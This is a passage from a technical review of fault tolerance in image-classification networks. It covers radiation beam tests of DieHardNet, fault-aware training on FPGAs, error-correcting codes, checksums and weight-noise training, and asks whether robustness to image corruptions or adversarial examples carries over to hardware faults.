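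Beam time was limited, so the team irradiated only the standard network and the full DieHardNet. These results therefore do not isolate training's share of the improvement. In the team's regret measurements on CIFAR-10, training contributed far less than clipping.

### Why the simulation promised more

Part of the gap may come from the choice of dataset. The simulated reduction was about a hundredfold on CIFAR-10 but only about sixfold on CIFAR-100. The paper does not specify which dataset it used in the beam tests. If it was CIFAR-100, the simulation overestimated the gain on the Pascal GPU by less than a factor of two.

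The simulated faults were also more harmful than the real ones. In the standard network, 23% of the simulated silent corruptions on CIFAR-10 were critical, compared with 6.5% of those in the beam on the Pascal GPU. The simulation often replaced a result with a random value. If these values were random 32-bit patterns, nearly half would have had a magnitude above 100. ReLU6 cuts such values to 6, or to 0 if they are negative. The simulation may therefore have contained an unusually large share of the faults that DieHardNet handles best.

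Real faults also strike parts of the chip that the simulation left out. NVBitFI changed only the results of floating-point instructions, while neutrons can also hit schedulers, caches and the circuits that calculate memory addresses. For example, a fault could make the GPU read a 2 from the wrong address instead of the correct 0. Clipping at 6 has no effect on this error, because 2 is below the limit. The beam results do not show how common such errors were. As Jonckers and colleagues point out, engineers can observe few signals inside a chip during a beam test, so they learn little about how its faults spread.

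Finally, the simulation measured what happens after a fault but not how often faults occur. The rate of critical errors depends on both:

$$\text{critical errors per hour} = \text{faults per hour} \times P(\text{critical error} \mid \text{fault})$$

Hardening lowers the chance that a fault is critical, but it can also increase the number of faults. DieHardNet's filter for NaN values raised register use by 16.4%. On the Ampere GPU, which had spare capacity, the filter ran in parallel with other work and exposed more of the chip to neutrons at any moment. With error-correcting codes off, DieHardNet had 34.5% more tolerable errors than the standard network, and its rate of critical errors was only 16% lower. If the total number of faults rose in the same proportion as tolerable errors, the chance that a fault was critical fell by nearly 40%.

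This also helps explain why DieHardNet's advantage grew to 2.7 with error correction on. The error-correcting codes protect the extra registers, and DieHardNet's tolerable errors fell by 77%, compared with 58% for the standard network.

### What the 93.22% figure measures

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list a "critical SDC coverage" of 93.22% for DieHardNet (SDC is silent data corruption) beside figures for seven other methods. A reader would take this to mean that DieHardNet prevents 93% of critical errors, but the number comes from a different comparison. On the Ampere GPU with the codes on, DieHardNet's critical rate was 93.22% lower than its own tolerable rate:

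$$1 - \frac{1.00}{14.75} = 93.2\%$$

The standard network does not appear in this calculation. On the Pascal GPU, the same formula gives the unprotected standard network

$$1 - \frac{3.53}{50.88} = 93.1\%$$

A network with no hardening can therefore reach almost the same "coverage". Compared with the standard network, DieHardNet prevented 72% of critical errors on the Pascal GPU. On the Ampere GPU, it prevented 16% with error-correcting codes off and 63% with them on.

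In that comparison, the four methods without beam tests have a coverage of 98% to 99%. The three methods besides DieHardNet that have beam tests have a coverage of 60%, 85.9% and 87.5%. These figures come from different networks and experiments, but DieHardNet is probably not the only method whose results looked better before a beam test.

### Testing the training by itself

In *Space DPU*, Vidmar, Maillard and colleagues (2021) come closest to isolating the effect of training. They worked for Xilinx, which makes FPGAs, and some of them had helped develop the training method of Zahid and colleagues. An FPGA stores the layout of its circuits in a configuration memory, so a bit flip there can change a circuit. The circuit then keeps producing errors until something repairs the memory.

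One experiment compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and one with simulated faults. The simulation was a very simple one that set random feature maps to zero with a probability of 1% after every activation function. Both networks then ran on the same type of FPGA board in a proton beam, with the same hardware protections. A repair circuit found and corrected more than 500 errors in the configuration memory during each network's runs.

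The team compared predictions made in the beam with predictions made without radiation. The beam changed 5.56% of the normally trained network's predictions, compared with 2.20% for the network given fault-aware training. In one case, the normally trained network recognised a sheepdog with 88% confidence without radiation but labelled the same picture "window shade" in the beam. In both networks, 7% to 8% of the predictions that kept the same label had a different probability. Those probabilities differed by an average of 12.6 percentage points after normal training and 1.6 after fault-aware training.

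This is good evidence that the training helps on a real device, and that the training faults don't need to closely resemble the real ones. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The figures come from a manufacturer's slides, which omit the number of test images and the margin of error for the accuracies. A single error in the configuration memory may also have affected several images before it was repaired, which would make the results less certain than if the errors on those images had been independent.

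*Accelerated Radiation Test on Quantized Neural Networks trained with Fault Aware Training* (2022) later compared differently trained networks on FPGAs under radiation, and also found that those trained with faults were more resilient. It describes this as an initial experiment, and the result is better evidence that fault-aware training helps than of how much it helps.

Noto (2025), in *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead injected faults into networks running on an FPGA board. The fault-trained networks resisted bit flips both in software and on the board. This checks that the real circuits handle injected faults much as the software predicts, but not that radiation causes the same faults. Noto also extended the training to quantised networks that were already trained, which partly addresses the objection that fault-aware training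 requires starting from scratch. These networks still need another round of training and validation.

For low-voltage memory, Stutz and colleagues used bit-error patterns measured on real chips, but the accuracies in their main comparisons come from flipping each bit independently in software. Weak cells in a real chip stay in the same places and may be close together. Their experiments with fixed error patterns showed that the pattern can matter a great deal, so a chip with strongly clustered errors would be a hard test of training on random flips.

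### Other ways to protect a network

Error-correcting codes, triplicated circuits, checksums and range limits each protect against different faults.

Error-correcting codes protect stored values, typically by adding eight bits to every 64, but they do not check arithmetic. In the beam tests, they reduced tolerable errors by more than half in both networks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues note that the codes cut silent errors about tenfold in ordinary scientific programs. They suggest that networks benefit less because many memory errors would have done little harm even if uncorrected.

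Triplication, which takes the majority result of three copies of a circuit, can correct an error of any size in one copy, but Ma and Bloom say it requires more than three times the chip area and power. They say engineers often don't triplicate large memories because three copies would take too much space. In *Evaluating Architectural, Redundancy, and Implementation Strategies for Radiation Hardening* (2022), researchers built nine versions of a matrix-multiplication circuit on a test chip and exposed them to neutrons, and the triplicated versions were more resilient.

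A checksum detects errors in a matrix product without repeating the whole calculation. If $e$ is a column of ones, then

$$(e^\top A)\,B = e^\top (AB)$$

The left side adds up the rows of $A$ before multiplying by $B$, and the right side multiplies first and then adds up the rows of the result. Here is a small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

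The rows of $A$ add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by $B$ gives (62, 72). The columns of $AB$ also add up to 62 and 72. If a fault turns the 22 in $AB$ into 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error.

But if the weight 8 in $B$ had already become 9 in memory, both sides would give 78 for the second column. The check would miss the error because the arithmetic is correct for the wrong weight. *ESupNNet* raises this limitation. A previously stored checksum of the weights could detect the change, but it takes up memory and, as Ma and Bloom note, can itself become corrupted.

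Range limits cut off values outside an acceptable range while the network runs. Like ReLU6, they catch very large values but miss wrong values of ordinary size. Engineers can add them to an already trained network, which is an advantage over DieHardNet.

This table includes the running times that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list for checksums and range limits:

| Protection | Main target | Cost in use | Beam test |
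|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-aware training | The kinds of error that training imitates | None, but training takes longer | Yes, on FPGAs |
| Full DieHardNet design | Errors in computed values | No added time, but 16.4% more registers on the Ampere GPU | Yes, on GPUs |
| Error-correcting codes | Single bit flips in memory | Extra memory and, on the Ampere GPU, more crashes | Yes |
| Triplication | Errors in one copy of a circuit | More than three times the area and power | Yes |
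| Checksums in software | Errors in matrix arithmetic | 23% to 57% more time | Yes |
| Range limits in software | Values far outside the usual range | 0.1% to 0.5% more time | One of two methods |

The paper's error detection rates for these methods are less reliable than its running times. The text lists a rate of up to 98.96% for checksums, but the table lists 60% and 87.5% for checksums and 98.96% for a range limit called Ranger. Researchers had tested Ranger only against simulated single-bit flips.

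*ESupNNet* itself handles errors in stored weights differently, using a small second network to check the main network's class scores for unusual combinations. For example, a picture that the main network labels "7" should normally get a low score for "6". The second network adds about 1% or less to the number of weights, and the main network needs no retraining. When the second network detects an error, the system can reload the weights and process the image again.

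In simulations with ResNet-50, *ESupNNet* caught 92.3% of the wrong classifications caused by altered weights but also raised an alarm for 3.8% of correct ones. At one image a second, that would mean about 3,300 false alarms a day, while real faults on the ground may be years apart, so it makes most sense where faults are frequent. Half of the correct classifications in the test came from networks with altered weights, so the false alarm rate for undamaged networks may be different. *ESupNNet* has not been tested in a beam.

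### Crashes

Training cannot prevent most crashes, because they usually begin outside the network's calculations. On the GPUs without error correction, crashes came mainly from invalid memory addresses, illegal instructions, failed program launches and driver failures. A program with a corrupted address stops before the network can produce an answer, however well the weights tolerate errors, so crash rates on the Pascal GPU were almost the same for the standard network and DieHardNet. The instruction-level simulation produced no crashes because it changed only the results of arithmetic.

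Error-correcting codes can make crashes more common. Turning them on multiplied the crash rate on the Ampere GPU by 3.13 for the standard network and by 2.19 for DieHardNet. With the codes on, about 73% of crashes occurred because the hardware detected two flipped bits in a word, could not repair them, and stopped the program. Without the codes, some of these flips would have caused silent errors or no harm. The extra crashes are less of a problem for a server, which can restart and process the image again, than for a vehicle, which may have to act before the restart is complete.

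FPGA systems have similar problems. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* cites beam tests in which programs froze, operating systems failed and processors reset, as well as wrong results. It therefore treats the whole path from the control software to the network's answer as the system under test. A system needs an external means of recovery, such as the watchdogs in the ChipIR test. One restarted the program if it stopped responding, and another power-cycled the computer if the whole machine froze.

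### Combining the methods

Vidmar and colleagues combined hardware protection with fault-aware training on an FPGA. They triplicated the small processor that controls the system, because an error there could stop the whole system, and used a separate circuit to repair the configuration memory. They did not triplicate the much larger circuits that run the network, and instead used fault-aware training to make the network tolerate errors in them. Zahid and colleagues found that training can also greatly reduce the amount of triplication a network needs.

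DieHardNet's advantage on GPUs is larger when error correction is on. This suggests that the two protections work well together, since error correction repairs memory while the network tolerates arithmetic errors. The combination still needs a way to recover from the additional crashes.

Checksums can also work with training. McCourt and colleagues simulated chips that detect faulty sums and leave out the affected terms. Training prepares the network for the missing terms. The combination avoids repeating the calculation, but no one has yet tested it on a physical chip.

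Where a network's weights gradually accumulate errors, as in a satellite, engineers can periodically reload the weights from a clean copy. Better protection allows more time between reloads. In Ma and Bloom's simulations, fault-aware training with their repair method roughly doubled the time before a network's error had risen by 5%, while an error-correcting code extended it by a factor of 1.62. For a 50% rise, the factors were 1.96 and 1.07. The code lost most of its benefit because, as damage accumulates, more words contain several wrong bits, too many for the code to correct. The simulation assumed that a third of particle strikes flip more than one bit, so the code would compare better on a chip where nearly all strikes flip a single bit.

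## Does training against one kind of disturbance protect against the other?

Training against one kind of disturbance sometimes protects against the other, but it can also make a network more vulnerable to it. Random changes to the weights during training made an image classifier about three percentage points more accurate on corrupted photographs. Adversarial training, which alters the images, made networks less tolerant of hardware faults. A literature search found no test of ordinary augmentation, such as AugMix, under bit flips, and none that combined dark or naturally corrupted images with faults inside the network.

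### Imitating image corruptions by scaling weights

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from the weighted sum that each unit computes. If a corruption adds $\epsilon_i$ to input $x_i$, the sum changes exactly as if each weight $w_i$ had been multiplied by a factor $\xi_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + \epsilon_i) = \sum_i (w_i\, \xi_i)\, x_i, \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \frac{\epsilon_i}{x_i}$$

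Inputs of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights of 1 and 2 give a weighted sum of 1.2. A corruption that changes the inputs to 0.4 and 0.3 lowers the sum to 1.0. Multiplying the weights by 0.5 and 1.5 also gives 1.0 with the original inputs.

The weight factors that imitate a disturbance depend on the image, so a set that imitates fog in one photograph will not imitate it in another. Dimming is an exception, because reducing every pixel to 30% of its brightness corresponds to multiplying every first-layer weight by 0.3, whatever the image shows. No factor can imitate a change to an input that is zero, and zero inputs are common after a ReLU.

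Trinh and colleagues extend the idea to a whole network. For a corruption $g$ of limited size, they prove that some set of factors $\xi_g$ satisfies

$$L(w;\, g(S)) \;\le\; L(w \circ \xi_g;\, S) + \frac{C_g}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

The left side is the loss on the corrupted training set. The first term on the right is the loss on the clean set $S$ after scaling each weight by its factor. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose constant $C_g$ depends on the corruption. The proof covers simple networks without normalisation layers. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards around the current weights, which Trinh and colleagues expect only at the end of training.

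Nobody knows $\xi_g$ for a corruption that has yet to occur, so their method, DAMP, uses random factors:

1. Split each batch into equal parts, for example eight.
2. For each part, multiply every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2.
3. Compute the gradient with the changed weights.
4. Average the gradients of all the parts and use the result to update the original weights.

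Training with DAMP takes about as long as ordinary training. The bound does not guarantee that random factors protect against real corruptions. To conclude that they do, Trinh and colleagues assume that robustness to easily simulated disturbances transfers to others. That assumption failed when Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network did worse in fog. DAMP's independent factors also imitate darkness poorly. Dimming requires all the factors to fall together, and with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a single factor of 0.3 is seven standard deviations below the mean.

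### How much weight noise helps with corrupted images

Trinh and colleagues compared DAMP with dropout, with SAM and with ASAM, a variant of SAM that measures each weight change in proportion to the weight. They show that ASAM is in effect DAMP with the worst factors instead of random ones. These are the error rates for ResNet-50, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Clean images (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Images converted to drawings (%) |
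|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 77.4 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 71.1 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 74.8 |
| ASAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 72.3 |

DAMP gained about 3 points over dropout on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, whereas AugMix gained 9 points on ImageNet-C but only 5 on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄. DAMP's weight noise resembles no particular corruption, which may explain why its gains on the two sets are similar. These gains are small enough that other training choices can matter as much. The standard ResNet-50 in Mintun and colleagues' comparison had a slightly lower error rate on ImageNet-C (58.1%) than DAMP did.

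The gain was larger for a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After 200 passes through the training set, its error on ImageNet-C was 55.6% with DAMP and 66.9% with dropout. Its clean error also fell by 5 points, so part of this gain reflects a better classifier. Each figure comes from a single run. When training also included two modern image augmentations, DAMP lowered the error by only about 1.5 points on each set of corruptions. Adding weight noise to augmentation can therefore help, but much of their benefit seems to overlap.

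The type of weight noise matters. Adding a random amount to each weight, instead of multiplying it, was only slightly better than ordinary training. The linear model helps explain this. If $\delta_i$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i (w_i + \delta_i)\, x_i - t\big)^2\Big] = \big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i - t\big)^2 + s^2 \sum_i x_i^2$$

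The last term does not contain the weights, so additive noise raises the loss by the same amount whatever the weights are. Multiplicative noise adds $s^2 \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$, which penalises relying heavily on one input. In a deep network, additive noise has some effect on the weights because later layers multiply the errors of earlier ones.

This difference limits how far DAMP's results apply to fault-aware training. A weight stuck at zero changes by 100% of its value, so the error is proportional to the weight, as in DAMP. Flipping a given bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by the same number of quantization steps whether the weight is large or small, which is closer to additive noise. Training with bit flips may therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images less than DAMP does.

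DAMP closely resembles the weight-noise training that made Murray and Edwards' networks more tolerant of removed weights. Similar training has therefore helped small networks tolerate damaged weights and large networks handle corrupted images. Trinh and colleagues did not inject hardware faults when they tested DAMP, so their results do not show whether one network gains both kinds of protection.

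### Adversarial training and faulty weights

Adversarial training looks for the change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one pixel $j$ may change. One might expect the protection to carry over to faulty weights, since a small input change is equivalent to some small weight change. The experiments point the other way.

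In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training lasted ten passes through the data, and adversarial training added five more on a mix of original and altered digits. To alter a digit, they moved every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raised the loss and repeated this 40 times, keeping each pixel within 0.3 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, they set more and more of the weights to zero.

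The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were stuck at zero. That fault rate is far higher than the 1% of wrong bits in Stutz and colleagues' low-voltage memory. With 40% of the weights stuck at zero, the adversarially trained networks averaged 70.4% accuracy on unaltered digits, down from 98.4% without faults.

Dangarikar and Merkel averaged only five runs, and at this fault rate the standard deviation between runs was 31 points. A 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 39 points on either side, from roughly 32% to the maximum of 100%. The result therefore indicates at most the direction of the effect. The five additional passes could also have caused the difference, because the ordinary networks did not receive them.

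Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary, which separates one label from another, away from the training images, and that faults then push it back. They acknowledge that their results do not prove this. A 2021 study they cite, by Tsai and colleagues, also found that adversarial training made fully connected networks more vulnerable to changes in their weights. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) concludes that adversarial training harms fault tolerance, but infers this indirectly, from a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

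### Bit flips on an accelerator

Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, where they injected faults into a real circuit. They built an accelerator for 8-bit networks on an FPGA and added a module that flips bits at the inputs of its multipliers. They tested 90 combinations of flip rate, bit position, number of affected multipliers and type of value, each on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They counted a failure whenever the network labelled an image differently than it did without faults.

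| Network and location of the flips | Ordinary training, failures (%) | Adversarial training, failures (%) | Adversarial training with strong weight decay, failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, feature maps | 39 | 64 | 47 |
| ResNet20, weights | 19 | 30 | 33 |
| ResNet56, feature maps | 28 | 56 | 42 |
| ResNet56, weights | 17 | 30 | 31 |

Across all 90 settings, adversarial training raised the failure rate from 29% to 47% in ResNet20 and from 22% to 43% in ResNet56. These rates come from a stress test with one flip every 10 to 500 calculations, so they are useful for comparing networks but not for predicting failures in service.

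Fasfous and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of values in each layer. A wider range needs larger steps between the 8-bit values, so flipping the same bit causes a larger error. For example, flipping the bit worth 64 steps causes an error of 1.28 when the step is 0.02, but 8.96 when it is 0.14. Adversarial training made the steps up to seven times larger in some layers. Fasfous and colleagues think the network's weights spread over a wider range to handle the unusual pixel values in the altered images.

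Fasfous and colleagues then trained with much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which brought the step sizes in the convolutional layers back to ordinary levels. The overall failure rate fell to 40% in ResNet20 and 36% in ResNet56. This closed only a third to two fifths of the gap, and failures from flips in the weights rose slightly. They point out that weight decay does not directly limit the learned scales of batch normalisation.

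The range also cannot be the whole explanation, because its effect depends on how large the typical values are. If every value in a layer were seven times larger, an error seven times larger would be no worse in proportion. A wide range does the most harm when a few extreme values stretch it while typical values stay small. Lower confidence may contribute to the rise in failures too. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points in both networks, to around 82%, and Jonckers and colleagues found that smaller errors can change the decision of an uncertain network. Fasfous and colleagues treat accuracy separately, so their experiment does not show how much of the rise comes from lower confidence.

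These findings are a poor guide to AugMix, which raised clean accuracy in its own tests. More varied training images might still widen the range of values, or they might make the network more confident and so less sensitive to small errors. A researcher could first test this without new training by injecting the same faults into an existing AugMix network and a standard network of the same design, then comparing their regret.

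### When the fault is in the camera

A faulty camera passes an altered image to a network whose calculations are correct, so image augmentation can imitate the fault directly. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, catalogued such failures and simulated 130 versions on German street scenes. They tested six car detectors, four that use one camera and two that use a pair. On clean images, the detectors had an average precision of 86 to 90 out of 100 for 2D bounding boxes.

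Faults in the image sensor lowered the score by at most about 4 points, whether the fault was banding (faint stripes across the picture) or up to 500 dead pixels. Most of the simulated dirt and scratches on the lens also had little effect, although the worst scratches reduced one detector's score from 88 to 60. Raindrops on the lens did more harm, reducing the single-camera detectors' average scores to between 67 and 74.

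Faults that affect the whole picture did the most damage. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of tiny colour filters that lets the sensor record colour. Simulating its loss cut the scores of all four single-camera detectors to below 10. Without added blur, uncorrected chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured fringes around objects, reduced their scores to between 7 and 56, depending on the detector and the strength of the aberration. Large changes in brightness and ice on the lens also reduced scores severely.

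None of the detectors were trained with altered colours, which may be why losing the colour filter worsened detection so much. The detector trained with random brightness and contrast was slightly more robust to brightness failures than the other single-camera detectors. Ceccarelli and Secci consider this insufficient evidence that augmentation helps and call for more specific tests.

Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, trained three classifiers on German, Belgian and Italian traffic signs, with and without images that imitate 13 camera failures. Training with these images improved accuracy on every type of failure. It also reduced the best classifier's errors on clean Italian signs from 46 to 9 out of 1,159. However, the augmented training set had 104 versions of each photograph, and every classifier trained for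 ten passes over its training set. The augmented classifiers therefore received about 100 times as many weight updates, which may account for part of the gain on clean images.

The researchers also trained one classifier on clean images plus a single failure at a time. For 12 of the 13 failures, training on the same failure helped most. With dirty lenses, for example, it raised the lowest accuracy from 74% to 96%. The exception was condensation, where images with a broken lens helped more. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most when it resembles the test corruption.

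Simulated darkness was easier to learn than excessive brightness. The augmented classifiers did well on images dimmed to a tenth of their brightness, but they still had serious losses on two of the three datasets when images were much too bright. Multiplying an image's brightness by six turns every pixel above 42 pure white, which erases the differences between those pixels. Dimming a clean image to a tenth keeps about 25 of its 255 brightness steps and adds no camera noise, so success on these dimmed images is weak evidence about real night photographs.

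Atif and colleagues also examined which parts of an image influenced the classifiers. In four examples, the regular classifier relied on many weak features and the augmented one on a few strong ones. Noise penalties, in contrast, favour spreading the weight across many inputs, which helps when one fails. If augmentation also concentrated the computation in fewer units, it might make the network less tolerant of internal faults. But four images are little evidence, and a small area of an image can still influence many units.

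### Testing both disturbances together

The nearest thing to a combined test is Dangarikar and Merkel's, which used attacked images and faulty weights at the same time. It also included pruned networks, from which they had removed the smallest weights before retraining. Subtracting their accuracies at a 40% fault rate from those without faults gives the loss due to faults:

| Weights removed by pruning | Loss from faults, unaltered images (points) | Loss from faults, attacked images (points) |
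|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| 20% | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| 80% | 26.0 | 34.8 |

At every pruning level, faults lower accuracy by 3 to 9 points more on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The two disturbances may therefore make each other worse, although the spread between runs is larger than most of these differences. Attacks also differ from darkness in that they target a network's weaknesses.

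The day-and-night comparison that Cavagnero and colleagues used to justify fault-aware training suggests a more direct experiment. It would train the same network in four ways and test each version by day and at night, with and without faults:

| Training | Night images without faults | Day images with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Loss due to darkness | Loss due to faults |
| Night augmentation | Direct benefit of augmentation | Whether augmentation helps with faults |
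| Fault-aware training | Whether fault training helps at night | Direct benefit of fault training |
| Both | Whether adding faults weakens the benefit at night | Whether adding night images weakens fault tolerance |

Testing on day images without faults would show how much the training reduces clean accuracy. The drop could be considerable, since Stutz and colleagues' network lost more than 4 points when trained with bit flips in its inputs, feature maps and weights together.

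Night images with faults would show whether the benefits add up. If $A$ is accuracy in that condition, the extra benefit of combining the methods is

$$A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{night}} - A_{\text{fault}} + A_{\text{ordinary}}$$

In an invented example, accuracy is 40% with neither method, 50% with night augmentation alone, 46% with fault-aware training alone, and 58% with both. The combination gains 18 points, 2 more than the sum of the separate gains of 10 and 6. A combined gain smaller than the sum would mean that the benefits overlap or that the methods interfere with each other.

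Regret by day and regret at night would also have to be compared carefully. A network is probably less certain at night, so a fault should change its decisions more often. But it also gets fewer night images right without the fault, which limits its regret. If it is right about only 40% of them, its regret cannot exceed 40 points, however vulnerable it is. The experiment should therefore also count changed decisions, as Fasfous and colleagues did.

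All four versions should have the same activation limits, layer order and number of weight updates, because clipping accounted for much of DieHardNet's improvement and Atif and colleagues' augmented classifiers trained for longer. Every version should be tested on the same faults, including kinds absent from training. The night photographs should be real. A small first experiment could use ResNet-18 and Lengyel and colleagues' day and night photographs of ten kinds of object.

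The number of training runs depends on how much the results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points between two kinds of training, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\, s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $s$ is 1 point, 16 runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference. With the 31-point spread in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, even a 10-point difference would take about 154 runs, so the faults should be mild enough to keep results from varying that much.
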